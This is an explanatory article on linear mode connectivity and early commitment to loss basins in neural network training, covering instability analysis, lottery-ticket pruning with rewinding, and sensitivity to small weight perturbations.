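# Early commitment to a loss basin in neural network training: evidence from linear mode connectivity

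## What are a loss basin and a linear path between two trained networks?

Two trained neural networks of the same design have linear mode connectivity if every network on the straight line between their internal settings does the task about as well as they do. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this property to test how much chance matters in training. They made two copies of an image classifier and trained each on its own random data order. When they made the copies at the start of training, only the smallest classifier produced a pair with linear mode connectivity. The larger classifiers did too when the copies were made later, but still early in training. This raises the question of what early training determines about the finished network, and whether that includes how it treats unfamiliar inputs.

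### Weights, loss and training runs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. ResNet-20, a small image classifier that Frankle and colleagues used, has about 274,000 weights, and VGG-16, an older and larger design, has 14.7 million. A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a single point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. Two networks with the same architecture (the same layers, of the same sizes) are two points in the same space, so a straight line can be drawn between them.

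The loss is a number that measures how badly a network's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct class. A network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of about 2.3. Error is a cruder measure, the share of examples the network gets wrong, and is 90% in the same case. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point in parameter space is the loss there, so good networks lie in its low regions.

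Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starting from random weights. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the slope for the whole data set, so a different order of batches sends the weights along a somewhat different route. Many training set-ups also crop or mirror each image at random (data augmentation), which makes the route vary more.

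A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same draws. Two runs "with different seeds" usually differ in everything random, including their starting weights. That comparison is too coarse for questions about early training. Frankle and colleagues hold the starting weights fixed and vary only the data order and augmentation. They call this remaining randomness SGD noise.

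Developers judge a trained network on examples it did not train on. In-domain test data come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-domain test data either come from a different source, such as photographs from another camera, or are designed to differ, such as sentences written so that a rule that worked in training gives the wrong answer. A good in-domain score does not show how well a network will do on out-of-domain data. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that networks with more weights than they need can represent functions that behave alike on the training data but very differently on other inputs.

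Developers seldom train a language model from scratch for one task. They first pretrain it on a large, general body of data, then fine-tune it by continuing training from those weights on a smaller data set for the task. Many fine-tuned models therefore share a starting point that has already been trained extensively. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks by averaging their weights, describes such models as much more linearly connected than networks trained from separate random starts. A barrier between two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model is therefore more surprising than a barrier between two networks with separate random starts.

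### The barrier on a straight line

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two trained networks. Linear interpolation means evaluating the networks

θ(α) = α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂, for α from 0 to 1.

At α = 1 this is the first network, at α = 0 the second, and at α = 0.5 each weight is the plain average of the two. The researcher computes the mixed weights, loads them into the architecture and runs the data through without further training. Mixing weights is much more likely to hurt performance than averaging two networks' predictions, which usually gives a decent predictor. A network's output depends on products of weights in successive layers, so a network with averaged weights may compute something far from the average of the two functions.

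The barrier is the height of the hump along the way, and two definitions of it are in use. Frankle and colleagues take the highest error on the line and subtract the mean of the errors at the two ends:

barrier = max over α of E(θ(α)) − ½·[E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)].

Entezari and colleagues subtract, at each α, the height of the straight line that runs between the two endpoint losses:

barrier = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [α·L(θ₁) + (1 − α)·L(θ₂)] }.

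Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1, the other 0.3, and the loss climbs evenly from one to the other. The highest value is 0.3 and the mean is 0.2, so Frankle's formula gives a barrier of 0.1 even though the path has no hump. Entezari's formula gives zero, which was the reason for the change. Two runs of the same training recipe normally score about the same on in-domain data, so the choice of formula hardly matters there. It can matter a lot when one endpoint is much worse than the other, as may happen on out-of-domain data.

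Both conventions are still in use. *REPAIR* (2022), a paper on repairing interpolated networks, uses Entezari's, while *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean of the endpoints. The two formulas subtract the same number at α = 0.5, and Kiss and colleagues note that the peak usually lies near there. Entezari and colleagues evaluated only the midpoint in their plots, after finding that searching over all α changed the result by less than 0.0001.

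How flat is flat enough is a judgement. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced values of α, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders, and counted anything under two percentage points of error as no barrier. Two networks that pass are linearly mode connected, a "mode" being a well-trained, low-loss solution. A basin is then a region of parameter space whose solutions are joined to each other by straight low-loss lines. (A related measure, the convexity gap, looks for the largest barrier on any stretch of the line instead of only from end to end.)

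### Curved paths, and why a straight one asks more

In 2018 two groups independently found that a bent or curved path of low loss can connect two trained networks even when the loss is high along the straight line between them. A high barrier had long been taken to mean that trained networks sit at the bottoms of separate valleys. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) trained two networks from different random starts, froze them, and joined them by a path with one movable bend. The procedure repeatedly picks a random point on the path, computes the loss of the network at that point, and shifts the bend to lower it. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, test error reached 90% on the straight line, which is no better than guessing, but never exceeded 7.3% on the path with one bend. On a smooth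 curve about one and a half times as long as the straight line, it stayed at or below roughly 7.0%, no worse than at the endpoints.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, started with a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line between two trained networks, then moved the chain off the line to where the loss was lower, using a technique from molecular physics. They connected ten networks for each architecture they tested. For the deep architectures, test error along the paths rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. They concluded that trained networks are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of distinct valleys.

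Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network partway along such a path. Once that network was at least about 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as the two independently trained endpoints averaged together. Averaging predictions helps only when the networks make different mistakes, so the networks on the path must differ in what they compute, not only in their weights.

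Mode connectivity is the discovery that a path, usually curved, joins two trained networks and keeps the loss low along its length. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) have since extended the evidence in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, building such paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match pictures with captions.

The straight line is a more demanding test because there is only one between any two networks, so there is nothing to search. The movable bend in Garipov's method has as many adjustable numbers as the network itself, and an optimizer searches through all of them for a low-loss route. Low-loss curved paths are also so common that finding one is little help in distinguishing copies that split early from copies that split late. Frankle and colleagues expected, based on the 2018 work, that curved paths would join all the networks they examined,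 including pairs with very high straight-line barriers. According to Yao and colleagues, straight low-loss paths typically appear when the networks share an early portion of training or when somebody has first reordered the neurons of one to match the other.

So two networks being in "separate basins" means only that the straight path between them crosses a region of higher loss. A curved path with low loss may well connect them, and probably does for most of the networks in this literature.

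### A network with two weights

These ideas can be checked by hand in a network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights. The network computes f(x) = abx, where the weight a multiplies the input and b multiplies the result. The correct function is f(x) = x, and the loss is (ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 has zero loss. On a plot of a against b, these pairs form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

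The straight line between the solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) has its midpoint at (1.25, 1.25). That network has slope 1.5625, so its loss is 0.5625², or 0.316. Along the line, the loss is 5.0625·α²(1 − α)², which is zero at the ends and highest in the middle. Because both endpoints have zero loss, both formulas give the same barrier, 0.316. The curve ab = 1 also connects the two solutions, passing through (1, 1), and the loss is zero everywhere on it. The two solutions are therefore mode connected but not linearly mode connected.

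The barrier between (1, 1) and either of the other two solutions is only 0.016. If barriers below 0.02 count as flat, then (1, 1) is linearly connected to both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), even though those two are not linearly connected to each other. Low curved paths can always be combined, because, as Draxler and colleagues observe, joining a path from A to B with one from B to C gives a path whose maximum loss is no higher than that of the worse of the two, but joining two straight paths does not generally give a straight path from A to C. Whether two solutions are in the "same basin" therefore depends on the particular pair and the chosen threshold, and a basin with a definite edge is an idealization.

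The barrier also grows without limit as the weights become more lopsided. Between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) the midpoint loss is about 600, though both networks still have zero loss. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove a similar result for any network where one can scale up one of the last two layers and scale down the other without changing the output. Such a network has zero-loss solutions with an arbitrarily high barrier on the line between them, even though a zero-loss path joins them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that flat lines are still found in practice because SGD may reach only a small part of the set of solutions. Entezari and colleagues make a similar point about scaling, noting that SGD tends towards solutions with balanced weights.

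The midpoint of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), a network that outputs zero for every input and has a loss of 1. Any continuous path between the two points, straight or curved, must pass through a = 0, where the product ab is also zero and the loss is 1. The two branches are therefore disconnected. Zhao and colleagues show that the same happens in larger networks of this purely multiplicative kind. When the network has l square, invertible weight matrices in a row and the data have full rank, the perfect solutions form 2^(l−1) disconnected pieces, however wide the layers are. The example here has two weights in a row, which gives two pieces.

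Yet (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute exactly the same function, so no test data, in-domain or out-of-domain, could tell them apart. Larger networks have such pairs too, because reordering a network's neurons rearranges its parameters without changing its function. A barrier is therefore evidence about where two networks lie in parameter space, and finding out whether they also behave differently requires comparing their behaviour.

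### What lock-in means

Frankle and colleagues write that, from a certain step of training onwards, the outcome is "determined to a linearly connected region". Lock-in means only that SGD noise can no longer change which basin the run ends in; the weights keep moving. Suppose a run of the two-weight network has come close to (1, 1), and two copies continue under different noise. One finishes at (1.1, 0.909) and the other at (0.9, 1.111). The loss halfway between them is about 0.0001, so the copies have settled at different places in one basin.

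Lock-in here means stability to the ordinary randomness of data order and augmentation. A network that is stable to that randomness could still leave its basin if someone changed the data or the learning rate. Every network locks in eventually, because copies made at the last step of training are identical, so the interesting question is when. Frankle and colleagues measured this by copying networks at many different steps, a procedure they call instability analysis. On test error, every network they examined locked in within roughly the first fifth of training.

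## When does a network become stable to the randomness of training?

Instability analysis has one main setting, the step k at which the researcher copies the network. Frankle and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Train a network from random starting weights for k steps.
2. Make two exact copies.
3. Train both copies to step T, the end of training, each with its own random data order and augmentation.
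4. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks, averaged over three sets of starting weights and three data orders.

They call the network stable at step k if this average is below their threshold of two percentage points. The margin allows for noise and roughly matches the small rises in error that the 2018 papers found along curved paths. It isn't very strict, since ResNet-20 finishes with an error of 8.3% and a network halfway between two "stable" copies could therefore make almost a quarter more mistakes than the copies do.

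The experiment covered five image classifiers. LeNet, a small, fully connected network, was trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were trained on the much larger ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes.

With k = 0, the two copies share only their starting weights. Only LeNet was stable, with error rising by less than one percentage point along the line. For the other four networks, error rose to that of random guessing, which is 90% on CIFAR-10. So identical starting weights are enough to put two runs in the same basin only in the easiest case.

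Copying later changed this for every network. An epoch here is one pass through the training data.

| Network and dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | the start | 0% | – | 1.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
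| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |

The barrier shrank gradually as k grew. The table shows the steps at which it fell below the two-point threshold, so a different threshold would change these steps somewhat.

The results in the table also depend on whether error is measured on training or test data. For the three smaller networks, both gave essentially the same barrier at every k. For the two ImageNet networks, the barrier was slightly higher on training error throughout. As a result, ResNet-50 became stable later on training error, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step that Frankle and colleagues tried. The gap was small, but the claim that every network becomes stable early holds only for test error. On training error, the largest networks are the weakest cases for early stability, which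 makes it harder to extrapolate to larger ones.

### Could the result be trivial?

Copies made at step k have only T − k steps left, so late copies might end up in the same basin because they have less time to drift apart, not because of the network's state at step k. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training every copy for the full T steps, regardless of k, with the learning rate (the size of each weight update) reset to the start of its schedule. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

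This rules out shorter training as the explanation for those two networks. That explanation was never very plausible there, since a copy made at step 2,000 of 63,000 loses only 3% of its training time. It is more plausible for ResNet-50, whose copies lose a fifth of theirs, but Frankle and colleagues reported the control only for the CIFAR-10 networks.

The error rates in the table suggest that the networks still have a good deal to learn when they become stable. If they had almost finished learning by then, the result would be trivial for another reason. ResNet-20 still gets about a quarter of test images wrong at step 2,000, three times its final rate. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are also closer in parameter space to their random starting weights than to their final ones when they become stable. The ImageNet networks are a less clear case because they are already closer to their final weights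 at that point.

The copies also move far apart. Two copies of ResNet-20 trained separately from step 2,000 onwards end up separated by more than half the distance that a network covers in the whole of training. The fraction is similar for VGG-16, about half for Inception-v3, and about a quarter for ResNet-50. Yet the networks on the straight line between each pair classify about as well as the pair does. Closeness cannot account for this, so the result seems to reflect something real about the shape of the low-loss region.

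Frankle and colleagues also checked for a barrier along the line between the two copies at every epoch, not only at the end. Unpruned copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 that finished in the same basin had generally been linearly connected throughout training. In one set of runs, however, copies of a VGG-16 with most of its weights removed separated at step 1,000, and a barrier appeared quickly and then shrank to nothing by the end of training.

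### Later replications

The basic pattern has held up well. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a "parent" network, copied it at different epochs, and gave the "children" different data orders. The barrier between ResNet-20 children fell close to zero when they copied the parent after two to five epochs, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found similar results for a wider residual network and a simple convolutional one. The ResNet-20 result agrees with Frankle's figure, since 2,000 batches of 128 images is about five epochs on CIFAR-10, but the two teams overlap, so this is not a fully independent check.

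Fort and colleagues also controlled for the learning rate schedule. Standard training recipes cut the learning rate sharply partway through, and smaller steps alone could keep children from moving apart. They repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and trained the children for as long as the parent. The barrier still disappeared within a few epochs.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) reproduced the experiment in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They trained groups of sibling networks on a shared data order up to epoch k and on separate orders afterwards. The average loss on the lines between siblings fell rapidly as k increased, for ResNet-20 and for the much deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. So the effect does not depend on using a shallow residual network or a ten-class problem.

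Di Carlo and colleagues then measured the curvature along the same lines, meaning how sharply the loss rises in the steepest direction away from each point. Curvature was higher in the middle of the line than at the ends, and this bump persisted to later values of k than the bump in loss. They argue that the noise in SGD pushes networks away from sharply curved places, so a network may be very unlikely to move from one end of the line to the other even when the loss along it is flat. If this is right, a run settles into a broad basin first and its location keeps narrowing afterward, so loss barriers only partly show when its final location becomes fixed.

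The step at which a network becomes stable varies, and some networks are stable from the beginning. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) looked for the simplest conditions under which copies made at initialization separate during training. A network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with plain SGD at a high learning rate, had a test-error barrier of 0.05 percentage points. Replacing SGD with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, raised the barrier to 2.9 points at Adam's high learning rate. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs reduced it to 0.2 points. Barriers also grew with depth, with harder datasets, and when layers applied the same weights at many positions in the image, as convolutional layers do.

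This makes LeNet look much less like an anomaly, since it is a shallow, fully connected network on the easiest dataset of the five, roughly where one would expect stability at initialization. It also means that the "3% of training" figure belongs to one recipe for ResNet-20 and should not be assumed to hold for a different optimizer or kind of data.

Two further studies tested smaller disturbances to training than a new data order. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made single controlled changes to the weights and found that networks keep becoming more resistant to such changes well after they are stable to ordinary noise. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch at step 200 of 9,536 while training a small language model. The barrier between the runs with and without this replacement was only 3%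 as high as the barrier between runs with different seeds. The two runs otherwise saw identical data, so this result does not show that the model would have been stable to a completely different data order from step 200.

### The link to pruning

The other half of Frankle and colleagues' paper concerns pruning, or permanently setting some of a network's weights to zero. Engineers have long known that they can often prune 90% of a trained network's weights and, after a little more training, lose no accuracy. Training such a sparse network from scratch usually gives a worse result. But in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin conjectured that a large, randomly initialized network already contains a small subnetwork, which they called a winning ticket, that could train alone to full accuracy.

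They find such a subnetwork by iterative magnitude pruning. They train the whole network to the end, delete the fifth of the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their original starting values, and train again. Repeating this many times leaves a very sparse network. The procedure doesn't save computation, because it requires training the network repeatedly, but it shows what a small subnetwork could have achieved.

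The method worked on MNIST, and the starting values mattered. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same surviving connections but drew new random starting values for them, the networks learned more slowly and lost accuracy after only a little pruning. But on larger problems, other researchers found that the method did no better than deleting weights at random, and nobody had a good explanation for the difference.

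Frankle and colleagues applied instability analysis to the sparse networks and found that the ones that succeeded were the stable ones. They pruned each network as far as they could with the method still able to work, which left 16.8% of the weights in ResNet-20 and 1.5% in VGG-16. LeNet's subnetwork was stable from initialization and came within 0.1 percentage points of the full network's accuracy. The subnetworks of ResNet-20, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were unstable and fell 2.4 to 3.2 points short of the full networks' accuracy.

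Frankle and Carbin had already found that the method could work on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a lower learning rate or a long, gradual increase in the rate at the start. Those versions turned out to be stable too. This is good evidence for the link between stability and the method's success because the earlier work had chosen the settings for accuracy, before anyone was measuring stability. However, the full ResNet-20 reaches only 88.8% accuracy with the lower rate, instead of 91.7%, so its subnetwork had an easier target to match.

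The more informative test was to change the reset. Instead of returning the surviving weights to their values at step 0, Frankle and colleagues returned them to their values at step k, which they call rewinding. The subnetworks that had failed now became stable for large enough k, and at about the same k they began to reach full accuracy:

- ResNet-20's subnetwork became stable at step 500, against step 2,000 for the full network.
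- VGG-16's became stable at step 1,000, the same as the full network.
- ResNet-50's became stable at epoch 5, against epoch 18.
- Inception-v3's became stable at epoch 6, against epoch 28.

Subnetworks with randomly chosen connections stayed unstable and inaccurate at every rewinding step, as did those with fresh random values, apart from LeNet's.

A network does not generally have to be stable to be accurate. An unpruned ResNet-20 is unstable at initialization but consistently trains to full accuracy from there. Frankle and colleagues also tested intermediate amounts of pruning and found that the two thresholds coincided only when between about 51% and 13% of the weights remained in ResNet-20 and between about 7% and 1.5% in VGG-16. With more weights, there are presumably many good solutions that a run can reach, and it does not matter much which one it finds. When few weights remain, a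 run that misses the right basin seems unable to reach a comparably good solution.

Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, give a more specific version of this explanation. Each round of pruning produces a trained network, and they checked for a barrier along the straight line between each round's network and the next. At high sparsity, there was no barrier between successive networks if and only if both had matched the full network's accuracy. With ResNet-20, rewinding to step 2,000 produced connected networks with full accuracy, while rewinding to step 250 achieved neither. The same happened with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where step 1,250 was too early and step 5,000 was late enough.

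In a successful round of pruning, the researcher deletes a fifth of the remaining weights and discards nearly all of the training, and the network still returns to the same basin when retrained. This works only if the weights it restarts from have already had some training. The original experiment shows that changing the data order after step k leaves the basin unchanged. For the question of early commitment, I think the pruning work mainly adds evidence that the basin also survives the loss of some of the network's weights, which is a different and in some ways more severe disturbance. Not every pair of successful networks need be linearly connected, though. On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found barriers between the earliest and latest successful networks, even though each was linearly connected to the next.

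The early phase does not seem to require much information from the data. Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, varied the data used to train the full network before the rewinding point. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 400 steps on the whole dataset were enough for pruning to succeed later. Training for 400 steps on a small random subset of the images worked as well, and so did 200 steps on only the easiest images. The full network is still unstable at step 400, so later noise can still change which basin it ends in. The sparse network becomes stable sooner, so these steps are enough for it.

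*Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) points out that a subnetwork that needs some training before it works is not a winning ticket at initialization, so rewinding does not strictly support the original hypothesis. To get a winning ticket at initialization, Oh and colleagues took a sparse trained network, kept only the pattern of surviving connections and the sign of each weight, and drew the sizes of the weights at random. After a change to the training method that reduced the influence of some auxiliary scaling parameters, networks built this way trained to solutions that were linearly connected to the original sparse network, with accuracy close to the full network's. A pattern of connections and signs can therefore be enough to determine the basin. Because the signs came from a finished network, the result does not show when during training the pattern forms.

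### What a flat line leaves out

The linearly connected region becomes fixed early, but Frankle and colleagues identify it only by the share of images that each network on the line classifies correctly. Two networks can have the same error while relying on different cues, for example if one recognizes a cat by its shape and the other by the texture of its fur.

Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images to which the two finished copies gave different labels. For the unpruned networks, they found about the same number of disagreements whether the copies had separated at the start or well after the point of stability, and they saw no relation between disagreement and the barrier. If early training fixed a network's behaviour along with its basin, one would expect the number to drop as the copies became stable.

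The sparse networks behaved differently. Copies of the pruned ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images when they started from step 0, and on about 350 once they were stable. Some of that fall is due to better accuracy, because two networks that are both right must agree. But disagreement also fell from half of the largest amount possible at their error rate to about a fifth, so the stable copies were more alike even allowing for their accuracy.

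Fort and colleagues found a different result for full networks. They divided the disagreement between two children by the amount expected if their mistakes were independent, and found that this ratio fell as the children separated later, even after the barrier had disappeared. Children in the same basin still disagreed noticeably, though less than children in different basins. This is hard to reconcile with Frankle's flat count, and the difference in scaling is unlikely to explain it, since full networks reach about the same accuracy whenever the copies are made. The safest reading is that sharing a basin limits how different two networks can be, but ordinary test images do not show very precisely by how much.

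Both teams counted disagreements on images from the same source as the training data, where most of the cues a network could use point to the same answer. To tell whether two copies have learned different rules, one needs inputs for which those rules give different answers. All of these experiments also vary the order of the data but not its content. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes the reverse setup, which fixes the noise and varies the training data, so any barrier must come from the data.

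## How small a change early in training sends a run to a different basin?

In instability analysis, the two copies see different data at every step after they separate. A barrier between them could therefore arise because the network is so sensitive at step k that any small difference grows, or because thousands of separate disturbances from the data add up to a large difference even if the network amplifies them little. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also gives researchers little control over the size of the disturbance, so they can measure nothing more with this method once a network is stable to ordinary SGD noise.

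Kwok and colleagues replaced the continuing noise with a single small change to the weights. They copied the network at step t, changed the weights of one copy by a known amount, and trained both copies to the end with the same batches, batch order and augmentation.

They also made the computer's arithmetic fully repeatable and checked that two copies trained without the change end up identical. Any difference at the end must therefore come from the one change at step t. The final barrier measures how sensitive the network was at that step, given the training that followed.

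The size of a change is relative to the network's random starting weights. A size of 1% means that the vector of weight changes is about a hundredth as long as the vector of starting weights.

Kwok and colleagues also ran Frankle's version, in which the SGD noise differs for the rest of training. A single change as large as one step of SGD noise produced barriers no higher than those in Frankle's version. This is expected, because Frankle's version includes a different first step and then adds more noise. Sensitivity to a single change is therefore a lower bound on the instability of normal training.

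### A single weight is enough at the start

In the main experiments, a wider version of ResNet-20 with about a million weights trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. A change of 0.01% at initialization was enough to produce a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied such changes to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights, and even changing a single weight produced a barrier. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not remove the barriers caused by early changes.

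The change to that one weight was much smaller than the rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor repeats the same calculation. So anyone who trains this network twice with the same starting weights and random seeds should still expect to reach two different basins, unless they also make the hardware repeat each calculation exactly.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) had already found that a tiny change at the start of training could matter this much, though they did not measure barriers. They changed one weight of a 14-layer residual network by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and repeated this for 100 runs. Pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When every source of randomness differed between runs, including the starting weights, they disagreed on 10.7%.

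The extreme sensitivity does not last long. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same changes at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through training, a change had to be about 10% of the starting scale to produce a barrier. That is a thousand times the size that was enough at initialization, and the single-weight result suggests the true ratio is even larger.

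These results make it unlikely that a network commits to a basin at a single moment. At each step, the network can absorb changes up to roughly a certain size without ending up in another basin, and this limit keeps growing during training. Frankle's point of stability is the step at which the limit exceeds ordinary SGD noise. The measured point of commitment would be earlier with smaller changes and later with larger ones.

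Some of the late growth in stability may arise because late copies have less training left and take smaller steps, as the learning rate falls steadily after an initial rise. This cannot explain the early drop in sensitivity. The learning rate was still rising at step 125, so the network became more stable while its steps were getting larger.

The same gradual decline appears in grokking, where a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), temporary disturbances that began later in training left lower barriers between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. This pattern held broadly across 70 runs on three tasks.

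When runs separate has a less clear effect on measures other than the barrier. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically at first, then let the randomness differ. Final accuracy varied nearly as much when the runs separated at epoch 50 of 500, by which time Frankle's ResNet-20 would have been stable for some time, as when they differed from the start. This fits Frankle's finding that unpruned copies disagreed about as often whether they separated early or late.

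*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also complicates the idea that sensitivity simply fades. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and made single tiny changes at ten points, with identical batches afterwards. After a change at step 2,000 and another 1,000 steps of training, the two copies disagreed about the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 27% of cases. After a change at step 4,000, they disagreed in only 1 to 1.5%. In two further runs, the checkpoints rated most sensitive were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so the timing varied widely.

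The learning rate accounted for much of this pattern, with a correlation of 0.98 between it and how far the copies' updates had separated after 200 steps. Liu and colleagues compared predictions and distances but did not look for barriers, so the copies may have stayed in one basin throughout. Even so, a model's predictions can be very sensitive 30% or even 70% of the way through training. Average loss hardly reveals this, as the two copies' losses differed by at most 0.06 in their experiments.

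### Does the direction of the change matter?

Kwok and colleagues changed the weights in two ways. A batch perturbation takes the gradient of the loss on a freshly drawn batch and rescales it to the chosen size. This amounts to one extra training step, so it moves the weights in a direction that training might have taken. A Gaussian perturbation adds to each weight an independent random number drawn from the distribution used to initialize the weights. It has no preferred direction, apart from keeping the usual balance between layers.

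At initialization, batch perturbations and perturbations in random directions both produced high barriers, so the sensitivity must come mainly from where the network is in parameter space rather than from the particular directions in which gradients push it. The result also means that the risky directions are not limited to a few that one could protect against.

Later in training, the direction of a perturbation matters, and networks withstand Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. This is probably because a random change is spread over all directions in a space of a million dimensions, most of which barely affect the loss, while a gradient points where the loss on its batch changes fastest. Kwok and colleagues therefore warn that results from training noise may not carry over to other disturbances. A network that is stable to a reshuffled data order could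 still leave its basin after an equally small change in a direction that ordinary training never takes.

### How far does the analogy with chaos go?

Kwok and colleagues call the early instability the "butterfly effect", after the idea that a butterfly's wingbeat could alter the weather weeks later. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, and there is a simple reason to expect the same in training. A step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. If two copies differ by a small vector δ and take this step on the same batch, the difference becomes approximately

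δ′ = (I − ηH)δ,

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. If the loss surface curves downwards in that direction, h is negative and the difference grows by a constant factor at every step for as long as the curvature stays the same.

In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, a small change to the weights near (0, 0) can change which branch of minima a run reaches. The curvature there is −2 in the direction that raises both weights equally, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a difference in that direction grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, or a thousandfold in 38 steps. A run that starts at (0.001, 0) ends on the branch where both weights are positive, and one that starts at (−0.001, 0) ends on the branch where both are negative. Once a run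 has reached (1, 1), only a change about as large as the weights could move it to the other branch.

ResNet-20 did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues tracked the barrier and the distance between the copies' weights during training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves were also nearly the same for small and large perturbations, whereas simple exponential growth would keep the distance proportional to the size of the original perturbation. They do not establish what drives the growth instead.

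Other researchers have found exponential growth under some conditions. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a small network on MNIST using the whole training set at every step, so the data introduced no randomness. At an unusually high learning rate of 10, the distance between almost identical copies roughly doubled each step for about 30 steps, then levelled off. They found no exponential phase at low learning rates. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, also build on a theoretical link between the curvature of the loss and chaotic training.

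These findings may not conflict. Thirty steps are about 0.1% of the ResNet-20 run, and a burst that short would be easy to miss on a curve covering all of training. The one-bit experiment also suggests a short period of near-exponential growth at the start. In one run that Summers and Dinneen describe, changing one weight by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ shifted accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (about 100 steps) and by more than 10 points after three. It is hard to see how so small a change could otherwise have a visible effect so soon.

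The weather analogy fails more clearly later in training. Weather stays chaotic, so a new disturbance next month matters as much as one today, whereas in the ResNet-20 experiments a disturbance must come early or be large to change the final basin. Someone who knew the weights exactly at initialization but only approximately afterwards would predict the final basin poorly, but someone who first measured them at step 2,000 could tolerate a much larger error.

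*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) gives more reason to doubt forecasts made from the starting weights. It maps which starting weights lead to which kind of solution, and describes the resulting regions as fractal, with detail at ever finer scales. These regions are basins of attraction, sets of starting points that lead to the same kind of solution, which differ from the linearly connected basins identified by measuring loss barriers. If the regions of starting weights that lead to different linearly connected basins are just as intricate, then in some places an arbitrarily small change at initialization could send a run to a different basin.

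### What makes a network stable sooner?

Kwok and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with different training settings, all of which reached 88 to 90% test accuracy. Two changes clearly improved stability. One was extending the warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate gradually rises, from 2% to 20% of training. The other was using a wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights, which improved stability more than any other single change they tried. Replacing SGD with Adam made the network less stable.

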